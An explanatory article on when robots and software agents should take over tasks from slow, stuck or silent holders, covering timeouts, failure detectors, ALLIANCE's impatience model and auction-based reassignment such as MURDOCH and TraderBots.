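# When an AI agent should take over a task from a slower human or agent

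## The choice between waiting and taking over

Task takeover is a problem in the design of robots and software agents. An agent that sees another robot, program or person doing a job slowly, or apparently not at all, has to decide whether to leave the job to them, ask about it, help, or do it itself. Computer scientists encountered the problem in networks of machines around 1980. It took different forms in robot teams, office assistants and aircraft systems that can take the controls from a pilot. As of 2026, agents built on large language models face it whenever they share a code base or wait for someone to approve a step.

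A task's *holder* is the human, robot or software agent that currently has it. A *takeover* happens when an agent starts or seizes a task that another party holds and has not handed over. *Reassignment* is broader and covers any move of a task from one holder to another, including by an auction or a central planner. A *timeout* is a set period of silence or lack of progress after which an agent acts. *Commitment* means keeping a task with its holder even when a better-placed agent appears. One reason to do this is that the holder usually has half-finished work and some knowledge of the job, which the better-placed agent lacks.

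### Slow, stuck, silent or paused

The holder of a task may be slow, stuck, silent or paused, and these four situations can look the same from outside. A slow holder is making progress and will finish. A stuck holder is still running but making no progress, and will never finish without help. A silent holder has stopped sending any signal, perhaps because it crashed or perhaps because it only lost its connection, in which case the work may be nearly done. A paused holder has stopped on purpose because it needs an approval or another party's contribution, or because an operator has suspended it.

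If the task's current holder is slow, the agent may need to wait or help; if the holder is stuck, it may need to help or take over. If the holder is silent, the agent has reason to try another channel. If the holder has paused the task, the agent should usually do nothing, because taking over would reverse the holder's decision. But a manager who is holding back a payment until she has phoned the bank looks the same to her software as one who has forgotten it.

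Gosmar, Coin and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)*, propose that software agents report enough about themselves for others to tell whether an agent is unreachable, stalled or waiting. Each agent sends a "heartbeat" message to a status server at an interval it declares. If nothing arrives for 2.5 intervals (25 seconds for an agent with a 10-second interval), the server marks the agent unreachable. A heartbeat shows only that the program is running, and a separate thread can keep sending it while the main work hangs. The heartbeat can therefore include a counter that goes up with each completed step, such as a call to a model or a tool. If the counter doesn't change for too long during active work, the server marks the agent stalled. Tasks waiting for approval, input, a delegated result or their turn in a queue never trigger that mark. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM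 Agents* (2025) also uses heartbeats to detect crashed agents, but it uses completion timeouts to detect stalled ones.

The status protocol is a draft that includes no trial of how well it sorts the cases. Its counter measures steps, not usefulness, so an agent making one pointless model call after another would look healthy until it hit a maximum duration, which the draft leaves optional. Another limitation is that a human holding the task sends no heartbeat.

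### Two errors

An agent that takes over too early may duplicate work the task's current holder was about to deliver, or interfere with the holder by editing the same file or reaching for the same object. It may also discard what the holder had learned. If the holder is a person who had decided to wait, the agent overrides that person's choice. An agent that takes over too late leaves the task undone and holds up everything that depends on it. Researchers on office assistants later called this loss the "wait cost" and included it in their equations.

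Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, measured something close to both errors in one experiment. They gave teams of one to five language-model agents sets of twenty programming subtasks. In some runs each agent had a fixed share of the work. In others the agents chose their own tasks, so a fast agent could take work that a slow one had not reached. Self-assignment reduced waiting, with the median gap between the slowest agent and the average falling from 2.64 seconds to 1.42. But agents also wrote to the same file at the same moment, overwrote teammates' earlier files, and started tasks whose prerequisites did not yet exist. The median number of failed tests was 19 with self-assignment and 4 with fixed shares. At the median, teams with fixed shares worked 1.36 times as fast as a single agent, while self-assigning teams worked only 0.88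 times as fast.

Haste clearly did more damage than delay there. But the slow agents were only seconds late, and agents could choose tasks without any firm rule about claiming them. Delay could easily do more damage than haste in a team with one member stuck for an afternoon.

A timeout can also fire when nobody should take over. *MASTA* (2026) describes a system in which language-model agents write formal models of security protocols and check them with a proof tool called Tamarin. Each check has a limit of 300 seconds, and the whole task has a limit of one hour. In one run, the agent responsible for the model hit the 300-second limit twice in a row. The component that assigns work left the task with that agent, and after revisions the two checks finished in about 254 and 129 seconds. Of 149 tasks, 14 had at least one timeout, and none reached the one-hour limit. A short limit on each step,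 with a much longer one before an agent loses the task, seems to have suited that work.

An agent has options between waiting and taking over. *A Design Space for Intelligent Agents in Mixed-Initiative Visual Analytics* (2025) lists four ways for a software assistant to time an action: immediately, after a fixed delay, after a delay it computes, or once another party acknowledges it. Only the last lets a party that never responds block the action indefinitely. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models agents that share one intermittently available human. An agent submits its question and continues with any work that doesn't depend on the answer. It can also keep searching the records, and if it finds the answer first, the question is withdrawn. In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026), the human supervisor of a struggling coding agent has a similar choice and can take control,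 check the agent's claims more closely, or let it continue.

### An illustration: the 12-minute newcomer

How the two errors trade off depends on what the newcomer knows about the holder's timing. In an invented example, a holder starts a task at minute 0 and has a 10% chance of getting stuck for good, which nobody can tell from outside. Otherwise, it finishes between minute 20 and minute 40, with every moment equally likely. A newcomer needs 12 minutes to do the task from scratch. It can take over now, or wait until minute 40 and start then if the holder hasn't finished.

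At minute 10, a working holder is on average 20 minutes from finishing. If the holder is stuck, the newcomer would wait 30 minutes and then work for 12. The expected time to completion is therefore 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 42, or 22.2 minutes, if the newcomer waits, and 12 minutes if it takes over. Takeover is faster on average, even though nothing suggests that anything is wrong, because the holder is slower than the newcomer.

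By minute 25, a quarter of working holders would have finished, so the lack of a result is mild evidence of trouble. The chance that the holder is stuck is now 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.75), or about 13%. A working holder needs another 7.5 minutes on average, while a stuck one means 15 more minutes of waiting and then 12 for the takeover, 27 in total. Waiting therefore takes about 10 minutes on average, which is less than the 12 needed to take over now.

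At minute 38, only a tenth of working holders would still be unfinished, so the chance that this one is stuck has risen to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1), or 53%. If it is working, it will finish in a minute on average, and if it is stuck, the delay will be 2 + 12 = 14 minutes. The expected delay from waiting is just under 8 minutes, which is still better than taking over.

| Minute | Chance the holder is stuck | Expected minutes if the newcomer waits | Minutes if it takes over |
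|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 22.2 | 12 |
| 25 | 13% | 10.0 | 12 |
| 35 | 31% | 7.0 | 12 |
| 38 | 53% | 7.8 | 12 |

So the case for takeover can weaken as suspicion of failure grows. In this example, the agent was right to take over when the holder was probably fine, but would have been wrong to do so when it was probably stuck. At minute 38, takeover would be worthwhile only if the chance that the holder was stuck exceeded 85%, because waiting two more minutes would settle the question with almost no loss. An agent that takes over whenever its suspicion passes a fixed threshold, such as 50%, gets both cases wrong.

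An agent can also take over too early if it looks only a short way ahead. At minute 25, the holder has less than a 6% chance of finishing in the next minute, which is too low to justify waiting for that minute alone. An agent that considered only the next minute would therefore take over, and would lose two minutes on average compared with waiting to the end.

If both parties can work on the task without getting in each other's way, the newcomer can start at minute 25 while the holder continues. The first result then arrives about 7.8 minutes later on average, sooner than with either waiting or taking over alone, but much of the work is done twice. Computing clusters routinely do this with slow jobs. Two robots cannot do it with the same box, and two agents should not do it when editing the same file.

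The result depends heavily on the assumption that a working holder always finishes by minute 40. Suppose instead that a working holder has the same chance of finishing in each minute, so that however long it has worked, it has ten minutes to go on average. As before, the chance that it is stuck starts at 10%. Waiting another minute uses up a minute but saves 12 if the holder finishes in it, so waiting is worthwhile only while the chance of that is above one in twelve. The chance falls below one in twelve when the probability that the holder is stuck passes one in six, after about six minutes of silence, and it keeps falling from then on. With this holder, longer silence makes it more likely that the holder is stuck and also strengthens the case for taking over, so a plain timeout is the right rule. The same silence justifies waiting for the first holder but taking over from this one, because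 only the first has a known time by which it must have finished if it is working.

### Why every timeout is a guess

Often there is no known time by which a working holder of a task must have replied. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson studied this situation in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985). In their model, running programs, called processes, must all settle on the same value, 0 or 1. Deciding who holds a task is a problem of this kind, because the old holder and the newcomer must agree on the answer. Every message eventually arrives exactly once, but it can take any length of time. The processes can run at any speed and have no common clock, and one of them may stop without notice. No process can therefore tell whether another has stopped or is just very slow. They proved that under these conditions, every protocol for the problem has a possible run in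 which the processes never decide.

The proof shows how a decision can be postponed forever. A state of the system is open if both outcomes are still possible. Some starting state must be open. Otherwise there would be two starting states, one that always leads to 0 and one that always leads to 1, that differ only in the input of a single process. If that process never started, the others would run identically from both states and reach the same decision, which is a contradiction. The proof then shows that from any open state, the messages can arrive in an order that delivers the oldest one and still leaves the outcome open. If a step settled the outcome, the result would have to depend on one particular process, but the others must be able to decide without that process in case it has crashed. Repeating this argument indefinitely gives a run in which no decision is ever made.

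The theorem rules out a guarantee, but workable methods are still possible in practice. Fischer and colleagues pointed out that more realistic assumptions about timing, or a weaker requirement such as finishing with probability 1, could get around it. An agent considering a takeover can measure how long the task's current holder has been silent, but if delays have no known bound, no length of silence proves that the holder is gone.

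Chandra and Toueg, in *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (1996), showed how to build on such guesses. Each process keeps a list of the others it suspects have crashed, and the list may be wrong. Its quality depends on completeness, which means that crashed processes end up on it, and accuracy, which limits how often working ones do. In their example, every process regularly sends a message that it is alive. If no message arrives from a process before its timeout, the others add it to their lists. If one arrives later, they remove the process and lengthen its timeout. If message delays are bounded from some point on, even by a limit nobody knows, the false suspicions eventually stop.

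Their algorithms also treat a suspicion as a hint and never act against the suspected process because of it. As long as a majority of processes are working, a bad detector can delay a decision but cannot produce two conflicting ones. Chandra and Toueg contrast this with the Isis toolkit, which expelled suspected processes from its groups, so a healthy process that was wrongly suspected in effect had to crash. Isis therefore needed timeouts near the worst case, which were more than ten seconds in the version then current. Chandra and Toueg's method could set them near the average.

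Similarly, the timeout before a takeover can be short if a wrongly suspected holder loses nothing, but it has to be long if the holder loses its work or its place. *MeshHeal* (2026), which looks for language-model agents whose work has quietly got worse, is an intermediate case. It isolates an agent only after a persistent shortfall against healthy agents on the same kind of task, and an isolated agent becomes eligible for a fresh test after every ten tasks. *MeshHeal* sets its thresholds by trial, weighing slow detection against the isolation of healthy agents. Lengthening the timeout after each mistake is harder to apply to takeover, because it needs many rounds with the same holder. A person who has just lost an important decision to a program that took over too soon may not offer it a second one.

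### The Contract Net protocol

In *The Contract Net Protocol*, Smith (1980) set out a scheme for sharing tasks among machines that much later work built on. A machine with a task to give away becomes its manager and announces it to the others, with a brief description of the task, who may bid, what a bid must contain, and a deadline. Idle machines compare announcements and bid on one that suits them. The manager awards the contract to the best bidder, which becomes the contractor and sends back a final report with the result, as well as interim reports if the manager requests them. Any machine can be a manager for one task and a contractor for another. Smith tried the scheme in a simulated network of sensors that tracked vehicle traffic, where processing stations had to find sensors spread well over their area and each sensor gave priority to nearby stations.

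In Smith's system, a manager whose task announcement draws no bids can repeat it and require an immediate answer. The other machines then reply that they are busy, that they are ineligible, or that they rank the task too low. Depending on the answer, the manager should wait, relax the conditions, or try again later.

The protocol offers much less guidance after a contract is awarded. Its deadline applies to bids, not to finished work. Bids are binding, so a machine can win several contracts at once, which it then queues in order of arrival. A contract may be waiting behind others, running, or suspended until a subcontractor reports, and a manager that has heard nothing cannot distinguish any of these states from a failed machine. Smith notes that a manager can detect the failure of its contractor, announce the contract again and award it to another machine. He leaves open how long the manager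 should wait before concluding that the contractor has failed, and what should happen if a contractor that was merely slow delivers its result after another machine has started. The manager at least has the authority to reassign the task because it awarded the contract. In a team without managers, no member has that authority. In ALLIANCE, a robot architecture of the 1990s, each robot had to judge from the passing of time when to take over a teammate's task.

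## Robots that lose patience, 1994 to 1998

*Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Cooperation* (Parker, 1994), an MIT doctoral thesis, describes ALLIANCE, a design for teams of two to ten mobile robots that break down often. ALLIANCE has no manager, bidding or two-way conversation, so that no robot's failure can stop the others. Each robot chooses its own tasks and can take over one that a teammate is still working on. For every task it can do, a robot keeps a number called its motivation. Impatience is the rate at which that number grows while the task stays undone. Acquiescence is a robot's readiness to give up a task after working on it too long without success.

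*ALLIANCE*, Parker's 1998 journal paper, illustrates the idea with two robots unloading a truck. Robot A carries boxes from the truck to a temporary store, and robot B carries them from the store to one of two conveyor belts, depending on the label. Then dirt covers A's camera. A can no longer find boxes, but it does not detect the fault and keeps trying to unload. No boxes reach the store, so B runs out of work, and its motivation to unload rises until it starts unloading the truck itself. A hears B announce this and gives up unloading. A may then try the conveyor task, where it will probably fail too, because its camera is still dirty. B can finish unloading and then move the boxes to the belts, so the job gets done although neither robot has diagnosed the fault.

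### The motivation formula

Each robot's software is divided into behavior sets, each of which is the code for one high-level job, such as finding a spill or moving it. Only one behavior set can run at a time, though low-level code such as collision avoidance runs almost constantly. Each behavior set has its own motivation, which starts at 0. When the motivation passes a threshold, which is the same for all behavior sets, the robot starts the job. While it works, the robot regularly broadcasts what it is doing. Without these broadcasts, its teammates would have to work this out by watching it, which robots of the time could do only in very simple settings.

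A robot's motivation m for a task at time t is:

m(t) = [m(t − 1) + impatience(t)] × feedback(t) × suppression(t) × reset(t) × acquiescence(t)

The impatience term is the amount the motivation gains in one time step. The other four terms are switches with the value 1 or 0. They multiply everything in the bracket, so any one of them can put the motivation back to 0:

- Feedback is 0 when the robot's sensors or memory indicate that the task does not need doing.
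- Suppression is 0 while the robot is running a different behavior set.
- Reset is 0 at the moment the robot first hears that a particular teammate has started the task.
- Acquiescence is 0 when the robot gives the task up.

Impatience has a fast and a slow rate. The fast rate applies when no teammate is announcing the task, since the robot then has no reason to stay idle. The slow rate applies when a teammate has announced the task recently and first did so less than a set time ago (the patience time). If several teammates are on the task, the robot uses the lowest of its slow rates, so that the slowest teammate still within its patience time can carry on. The fast rate applies again when the patience time ends, even if the teammate is still announcing the task, or when the teammate has been silent for longer than a separate timeout.

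ALLIANCE therefore treats a robot that goes silent while working on a task differently from one that keeps transmitting. It does not distinguish a slow robot from one that is stuck or has paused on purpose. If any of these keeps announcing the task without finishing it, an idle teammate can take over when the patience time ends.

The suppression switch stops a busy robot from building up motivation to take over other tasks, but its patience time keeps running. When the robot finishes a long job, its patience with a teammate may already have run out, in which case its motivation climbs at the fast rate from the start. By the formula, a robot can therefore lose its task soon after a teammate becomes free, even if that teammate has spent no time idle.

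### One reset per teammate

A robot's motivation to do a task drops to 0 when it first hears a teammate announce that task, which gives the teammate the full patience time. Each teammate can cause this reset only once per task. Parker set this limit because a robot that kept trying and failing could otherwise stop the team from ever completing its mission.

Suppose the threshold is 100 and the slow rate is 2 per second, so a takeover comes after 50 seconds. The robot holding the task has a loose gripper, so it drops the task and starts again every 30 seconds. If every new start reset the teammate's motivation, that motivation would never get above 60 and nobody would take over. If only the first start resets it, the teammate starts the task 50 seconds after the first announcement. In a team of five, four failing robots could each reset the fifth one's motivation once, so the delay has a limit,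 which grows with the size of the team.

The limit also disadvantages a robot that has fixed its problem and starts the task again, because its teammates still count from its first announcement and give it no extra time.

### When the holder gives up

A robot holding a task has two acquiescence times. One is how long it works on the task before yielding to another robot that has announced the same task. The other is how long it works before giving up even if no other robot has announced the task, which lets a robot that is making no progress try something else. Parker found that two or three times the task's expected duration worked well for the second.

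A takeover therefore does not oblige the holder to stop. If a teammate starts the task before the holder is ready to yield, both work on it for a while. The formula does not quite fit this account, because its reset switch also applies to a robot already doing the task. Read literally, a holder that heard a teammate announce its task for the first time would drop to zero motivation and stop at once, however briefly it had been working. But the thesis describes holders that continue alongside the newcomer, which implies that the reset was meant only for waiting robots.

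### Learning how long to wait

In ALLIANCE, a person has to choose the rates and times. In the extended version, L-ALLIANCE, each robot times itself and its teammates on the tasks it can do. It calculates a robot's expected time for a task by averaging roughly the last five attempts and adding one standard deviation, a measure of how much the durations vary. A robot that takes 40 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 10, has an expected time of 50 seconds. A longer record would make the robots slow to notice that a teammate had got worse, while a shorter one would give poor predictions. On training missions the robots pick tasks at random and never take over from each other, so even slow attempts can run to the end. On real missions they apply what they have learned and keep updating it.

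The slow rate is the threshold divided by the patience time. With a threshold of 100 and a patience time of 50 seconds, the rate is 2 per second, and the motivation reaches the threshold exactly when the patience time ends.

Parker compared three rules for setting the patience time. They differ in whether they use the newcomer's own record or the holder's, and in when the holder yields. In an invented example, the newcomer has the expected time of 50 seconds from above, and the holder has an expected time of 65 seconds. The holder is on course to finish at 60 seconds. The newcomer must start from zero and will need its average of 40 seconds.

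| Rule | Newcomer takes over after | Holder yields after | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Distrust performance knowledge about teammates" | its own expected time (50 s) | its own expected time (65 s) | Both work from 50 s, and the holder finishes at 60 s |
| "Let the best robot win" | its own expected time (50 s) | the shortest expected time in the team (50 s) | The holder stops at 50 s, and the newcomer finishes at 90 s |
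| "Give robots a fighting chance" | the holder's expected time (65 s) | its own expected time (65 s) | The holder finishes at 60 s |

Under "let the best robot win", the takeover delays the task by 30 seconds, even though the newcomer is faster. If the newcomer could continue from where the holder stopped, it would have only a sixth of the work left to do. It would need about 7 seconds and finish at about 57 seconds, only 3 seconds sooner than the holder would have finished alone.

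Leaving the standard deviation aside, a newcomer that waits for as long as it would need to do the task itself, and then starts from scratch, finishes after twice its own time. The takeover saves time only if the holder would have taken longer than that. Waiting this long also limits the delay, because a faster holder finishes before any takeover, and with a slower one the task takes at most twice as long as it would have if the newcomer had started at once. This is a good reason for a newcomer to base its wait on its own time when the teammate is unknown. With a familiar teammate, though, this rule ignores how long that teammate normally takes, which is the most useful information available.

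Parker tested the rules in simulation, with 2 to 20 robots, 1 to 40 tasks, and 200 random runs for each combination of settings. Early takeover did at least as well as waiting when the newcomer could build on the holder's work. When the newcomer had to start again, the outcome depended on how much the robots differed in speed and how much other work there was. In missions with one to two and a half tasks for every robot able to do a given task, "let the best robot win" did better when some robots could need more than about seven times as long as others. Waiting for the holder's normal time did better when the slowest needed less than about four times as long. With more tasks per robot, early takeover wasted effort on tasks that another robot was already doing, while other tasks had not been started. "Distrust performance knowledge" generally used the most energy, because two robots often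 did the same task.

Parker did not model breakdowns separately in these simulations, but treated a failed robot as a slow one, reasoning that the rules treat both the same way. Unlike a slow robot, though, a broken one never finishes its task, so the results probably understate the downside of patience.

Her final rule keeps the timing of "let the best robot win" but changes the order in which robots choose tasks. A robot first looks for tasks that nobody is doing and that it expects to do faster than any teammate, starting with the longest. If there are none, it stays idle until a "boredom" counter passes its own threshold. Then it considers everything else it can do, including tasks a teammate is already doing, starting with the shortest. In an earlier version, robots simply took the longest task first, which generally left each task to the robot that was worst at it.

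The fast rates produce this order. The designer sets a shortest and a longest delay, say 1 and 5 seconds, and L-ALLIANCE gives each task a delay in that range based on its expected time. If the expected times run from 20 to 100 seconds, a robot waits 1 second before starting a 100-second task if it is the best robot for that task, and 5 seconds if it isn't.

Finding the best possible allocation is NP-hard, so no known method finds it efficiently for large missions. Parker could calculate it for 496 small combinations of robots and tasks. Averaged over groups of similar missions, the final rule came within 20% of the optimum in both time and energy. In the worst case, the mission took 28% longer than the optimum.

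The penalty for failure seems counterproductive for tasks that only one robot can do. After a failure, a robot records the time it spent multiplied by a penalty, which raises its expected time for the task. If the task is one it takes shortest first, the robot then turns to something else. But a robot takes tasks that only it can do longest first, so by the formula each failure moves such a task further up its list. A robot with a broken gripper could return again and again to waste that only it was built to move, instead of turning to other jobs it could do.

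The thesis recommends the final rule in general, but the holder's normal time where speeds differ only mildly and a newcomer has to start the task again. The settings in the journal paper match neither recommendation. Parker sets the patience time to the newcomer's own expected time, and the holder yields after its own expected time. This combines the timing of "distrust performance knowledge" with the task order of the final rule. Based on the thesis's results, it should lead to more duplicated work than either recommended setting.

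### The experiments with real robots

Parker's *Adaptive Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Teams* reports more than 50 logged runs of a mock hazardous-waste cleanup and more than 30 of a box-pushing task. In the cleanup, small wheeled robots had to find "spills" of cylindrical pucks, carry the pucks to a safe place, and return to the entrance every few minutes to report progress.

The version in the journal paper had two spills and three robots, named GREEN, BLUE and GOLD. In an undisturbed run, GREEN followed the walls to locate the spills while the others waited. GREEN then moved the left spill and BLUE moved the right one. GOLD had nothing else to do, so its motivation to report progress passed the threshold first, and it took on that task.

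Parker then disturbed the team in three ways. When she obstructed GREEN during its search, BLUE's patience ran out and it searched for the spills itself, and GREEN gave up its search. BLUE searched by wandering because the side sensors it needed to follow walls had failed in earlier runs. In another run she removed BLUE while it was moving the right spill. GOLD took over that job, which left no robot free to report, so GREEN and GOLD both had to interrupt their carrying to report. When she removed GOLD, the two remaining robots likewise had to report between trips with the pucks.

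She presents these as typical examples from many runs. In each, the experimenter had hindered or removed the robot holding the task, so a takeover was the right response. The examples are good evidence that a team can recover from a failure without a manager. They do not measure how often a robot would take a task from a healthy robot that was temporarily slow.

The box-pushing task comes closer to that question. Two wheeled R-2 robots pushed a long box across a room, one at each end. Neither could push again until the other end had moved. When Parker seized one robot and switched it off, the other paused for about 5 to 8 seconds, drove to the far end and pushed there. It then went back and forth between the ends. When she returned the first robot, the other went back to pushing at one end only.

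In a second experiment, she replaced one R-2 with Genghis-II, a six-legged robot that pushed more slowly. The remaining R-2 left the far end to Genghis-II and pushed less often, which kept the box roughly straight. It could do this because its slow rate of impatience was lower for Genghis-II than for another R-2. When she then removed the R-2, Genghis-II could not get to the other end of the box and walked away.

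This success depended on giving the slower teammate more time. Parker writes that L-ALLIANCE could learn such differences. But under the settings in the journal paper, an R-2's patience depends only on its own speed and is the same for every teammate. With those settings, an R-2 could have lost patience with Genghis-II and left its own end of the box to take over the other end.

Some failures were unplanned. Parker recalls looking away from the box-pushing robots and turning back to find one carrying out the whole mission alone, because a processor board in the other had failed. She also ran the cleanup with the broadcasts switched off, ten times with two robots and ten times with three. Each robot behaved as if it were alone. The teams still completed the mission, but several robots searched for the same spill and made the same reports.

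### What Parker proved

Parker proved that, under certain conditions, an ALLIANCE team either completes its mission or suffers a robot failure. If a robot fails, the only tasks that can be left undone are those it was built to do and those that depend on its abilities. The theorem requires at least one robot able to do each task, rates of impatience above zero, and a finite threshold. It also requires "progress when working", which means that each time a robot works on a task, it must either fail at it or stay with it long enough to reduce the remaining work by some minimum amount. Any increase in the remaining work must be caused by something outside the team.

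The proof first shows that some robot will always take up an unfinished task. An idle robot's motivation keeps rising, and each teammate can reset it only once, so it eventually passes the threshold. Once the robot has started, it may finish, carry on, give up, yield to a teammate, or work alongside one. In every case, the remaining work falls by at least the minimum. If a task has 100 units of work and every spell removes at least 2, it takes at most 50 spells. So if each spell is long enough, the mission will end whatever the exact patience times are, though they affect how long it takes and the theorem sets no limit on that time.

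The impossibility result of Fischer and colleagues does not apply here, because the robots never have to agree on which of them holds a task. Two robots can believe at the same time that a task is theirs, which leads to duplicated work but not to missions that never end.

The requirement that robots never increase the remaining work is the hardest to meet. It mostly held in the cleanup, because a puck that one robot has moved stays moved when another takes over. It fails for any task that a new robot has to restart, because the takeover restores the full amount of work. Two robots that each give up after 50 seconds could pass a 60-second task of this kind back and forth forever. L-ALLIANCE might break the cycle by lengthening the robots' expected times for the task, if each robot recorded its abandoned attempts as failures.

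Robots can also get in each other's way or undo finished work. The condition allows them to slow each other down, but not to stop all progress. In the cleanup runs, two robots sometimes mistook each other's grippers for pucks, grabbed them and lifted. Others jammed together until a person freed them. Parker also mentions that a robot might malfunction and scatter waste the team had already moved. She considered the condition reasonable for most missions, which seems fair for carrying pucks. It would be much less safe to assume for jobs such as assembly, where a bad step can ruin earlier work.

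The theorem's allowance for failures is also wide. In one of Parker's examples, five robots can move a spill and report progress, but only a sixth can find it. If the sixth fails, the team does nothing useful, yet the theorem still holds because every unfinished task depended on the failed robot. Parker proved a stronger result, completion with probability 1, for robots that never fail and always know what their teammates are doing. But that result assumes unlimited patience, so no robot ever takes over from another.

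### Assumptions and dependent tasks

Parker assumes that robots using ALLIANCE can detect the effects of their own actions at least some of the time. The same goes for what teammates with the same abilities are doing and what effect it has. Parker also assumes that the robots share a language and do not lie or work against each other, so ALLIANCE has no check on a robot that falsely announces a task. Parker does not assume that radio contact is reliable, that sensors are perfect, that a failing robot can report its failure, or that anyone has a complete picture of the situation.

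L-ALLIANCE adds two assumptions: that a robot's recent average predicts how it will perform next, and that when a robot announces a task and the task then gets done, that robot did it. Parker concedes that the second isn't always true. A robot could get a good record from work that someone else finished, and its teammates would then misjudge how long to wait for it.

No term in the motivation formula represents permission. In the cleanup, the person in charge receives reports and can send in more robots. If that person wanted a task left alone for an hour, the designer would have to build this into the feedback switch, because otherwise the robots would treat the task as work nobody was doing.

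In the journal paper, Parker names the restriction to independent subtasks as the main weakness of ALLIANCE. In her example, two cleaning robots have to empty the bins and clean the floor, but they usually spill some garbage while emptying, so the bins should come first. A designer can specify that order in advance, or the settings may happen to produce it. Otherwise the robots clean the floor, spill garbage on it and have to clean it again. They eventually finish, but they have added to their own work, a case the termination theorem excludes. A takeover could cause the same problem, since an idle robot responds to a task that has stayed undone for too long and cannot tell when a teammate has a good reason for leaving it until last.

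Parker had rejected negotiation because the schemes of the time, including Smith's contract net, did little to address what happened after a robot accepted a task. She acknowledged that her robots lost some efficiency by not dividing up the work beforehand, and suggested that combining negotiation with impatience might have the benefits of both.

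## Auctions and repeated reassignment, 1999 to 2010

ALLIANCE robots decided when to take over a task by how long it had stayed undone. In the auction systems that followed, each robot bid according to how well it could do the task at that moment, and the best bidder got it. A robot could therefore lose a task to a better-placed teammate even if it wasn't slow. It could also keep a task it was failing at if its bid still looked good.

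The systems differed mainly in how often they compared bids. M+, a 1999 design, did so only when a new task appeared. Gerkey and Matarić (2004), in *A formal analysis and taxonomy of task allocation in multi-robot systems*, call it the first market-based method for robot teams. Some other designs compared bids every second, and others only when a contract ran out.

### Displacement within a second

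*Broadcast of Local Eligibility for Multi-Target Observation* (Werger and Matarić, 2000) introduced BLE, a system for robots that keep moving targets in view. Once a second, each robot broadcasts a score for every task, based for example on its distance from the target. The team then finds the robot and task with the highest score, pairs them, sets both aside and repeats the step with the rest. A robot loses its task as soon as a teammate outscores it. Already holding the task gives a robot no advantage unless its work so far has raised its score, for example by bringing it closer to the target.

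Always taking the best remaining pair can waste a versatile robot. Suppose robot A scores 10 on target 1 and 9 on target 2, while robot B scores 9 on target 1 and 0 on target 2. BLE gives target 1 to A, which leaves B with a target it cannot see, for a total of 10. The opposite assignment would total 18. Gerkey and Matarić pointed out in 2004 that BLE never gets less than half of the best possible total. They also tested an exact method, which solved problems with tens of robots and tasks in under a millisecond on a 700 MHz processor. A team could therefore recalculate the best assignment every second, and any reason to leave a task with its holder would have been the time or work lost in switching.

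A more serious weakness is that a score of this kind measures how well placed a robot is, but not whether it is making progress. For example, a robot with jammed wheels and a working camera can keep reporting an excellent view of the target.

### Contracts that expire

*Sold!* (Gerkey and Matarić, 2002) describes MURDOCH, a variant of the contract net that adds a check on progress. The auctioneer, which may be a robot or a program acting for a user, takes bids for 1.5 seconds and awards the task to the best bidder for a limited time. It then monitors the winner's progress and periodically sends a renewal, which the winner must acknowledge. If the winner doesn't acknowledge a renewal or progresses too slowly, the auctioneer can give the task to another robot. The first robot stops on its own when its contract expires.

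That last rule deals with a problem that remains with a plain timeout, when a silent robot may still be working and the team cannot tell it to stop. Under the rule, a properly working robot stops when its contract expires, even if its radio has failed. But a healthy robot also stops if it merely loses contact, and the rule fails if a faulty robot keeps working after its contract expires.

Because the auctioneer awarded the task, it has the authority to withdraw and reassign it. A teammate that thinks it could do better cannot take over the task while the contract runs.

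Gerkey and Matarić tested MURDOCH on a version of the box-pushing task. Two robots pushed a box that hid the goal from them. A third, the watcher, stood on the far side, measured the angle of the box with a laser, and auctioned the two pushing jobs in three-second contracts. If the box needed about the same push as before, the watcher renewed the contracts. Otherwise it let them expire and held new auctions, starting with the end that needed the faster push. When only one pusher was left, it won the more urgent end each time, so it alternated between the two ends.

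They ran ten trials in each of four conditions:

- Both pushers worked throughout.
- The experimenters switched one pusher off after about 1.2 metres.
- They cut the power to one pusher's motors but left its computer and radio on.
- They switched one pusher off and later brought it back.

The team got the box to within half a metre of the goal in 36 of the 40 trials, with one failure in each condition. In three of the failures the box turned too far, and in the fourth the watcher stopped too early. Breakdowns did not visibly reduce the success rate, though ten trials per condition were too few to reveal a small effect.

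They did cause delays, and the robot with the dead motors caused the longest. It was still in contact and kept bidding to push, so the watcher had to notice that its end of the box was not moving and exclude it from later auctions. The auction determined who should take over, but the designer still had to set a timeout for giving up on the robot holding the task.

In a longer trial of about three hours, seven robots and a desktop computer completed 49 randomly generated tasks, such as guarding a spot or pushing small boxes to the edge of the room. Twelve times, a robot with a low battery withdrew from bidding and went to recharge. When no suitable machine was free, the system returned an error suggesting that the user resubmit the task later, rather than interrupting a robot that was already working.

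### When messages and robots fail

TraderBots, a system from Carnegie Mellon University, lets robots trade tasks. Each robot earns virtual money for completed tasks and pays for the resources it uses, so it gains by selling a task to a teammate that can do it more cheaply. An agent called the OpTrader auctions the first tasks on the operator's behalf. Dias, Zinck and colleagues tested the system in *Robust Multirobot Coordination in Dynamic Environments* (2004) with three robots that had to visit 23 places. The researchers blocked a share of the messages, or disabled one robot's laser or direction sensor partway through. Each figure below is an average of three runs. Some counts of completed visits exceed 23 because they include duplicates.

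| Condition | Total distance (m) | Visits completed |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | 121 | 21.0 |
| One robot partly disabled | 140 | 22.0 |
| 20% of messages lost | 140 | 24.0 |
| 40% lost | 153 | 24.7 |
| 60% lost | 162 | 25.3 |
| 80% lost | 151 | 22.3 |
| 100% lost | 159 | 21.0 |

Losing some of the messages did about as much harm as losing all of them. When robot A sells a task to robot B, B sends back an acceptance. If that acceptance is lost, A cannot tell whether B has the task, so both keep it and drive to its location. At higher loss rates, a bid or award is usually lost before B can accept, so A does the task itself. The differences between the higher loss rates are small given only three runs each, but this explanation fits the number of duplicate visits, which peaked at 60% message loss.

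The partly disabled robot sold all its remaining tasks as soon as it detected the fault, at a loss if necessary, so nobody had to decide whether to take the work from it. This is the easiest kind of handover, but it only works if the robot detects its own fault, and the MURDOCH robot had not detected that its motors were dead.

A robot that has stopped completely cannot sell its tasks, so in TraderBots each robot remembers which tasks it has sold and to whom. If it learns that a buyer is dead, it asks the other robots whether any of them has since bought the task from that buyer. If none has, it takes the task back. Responsibility therefore passes back along the chain of sales rather than to a teammate that never held the task.

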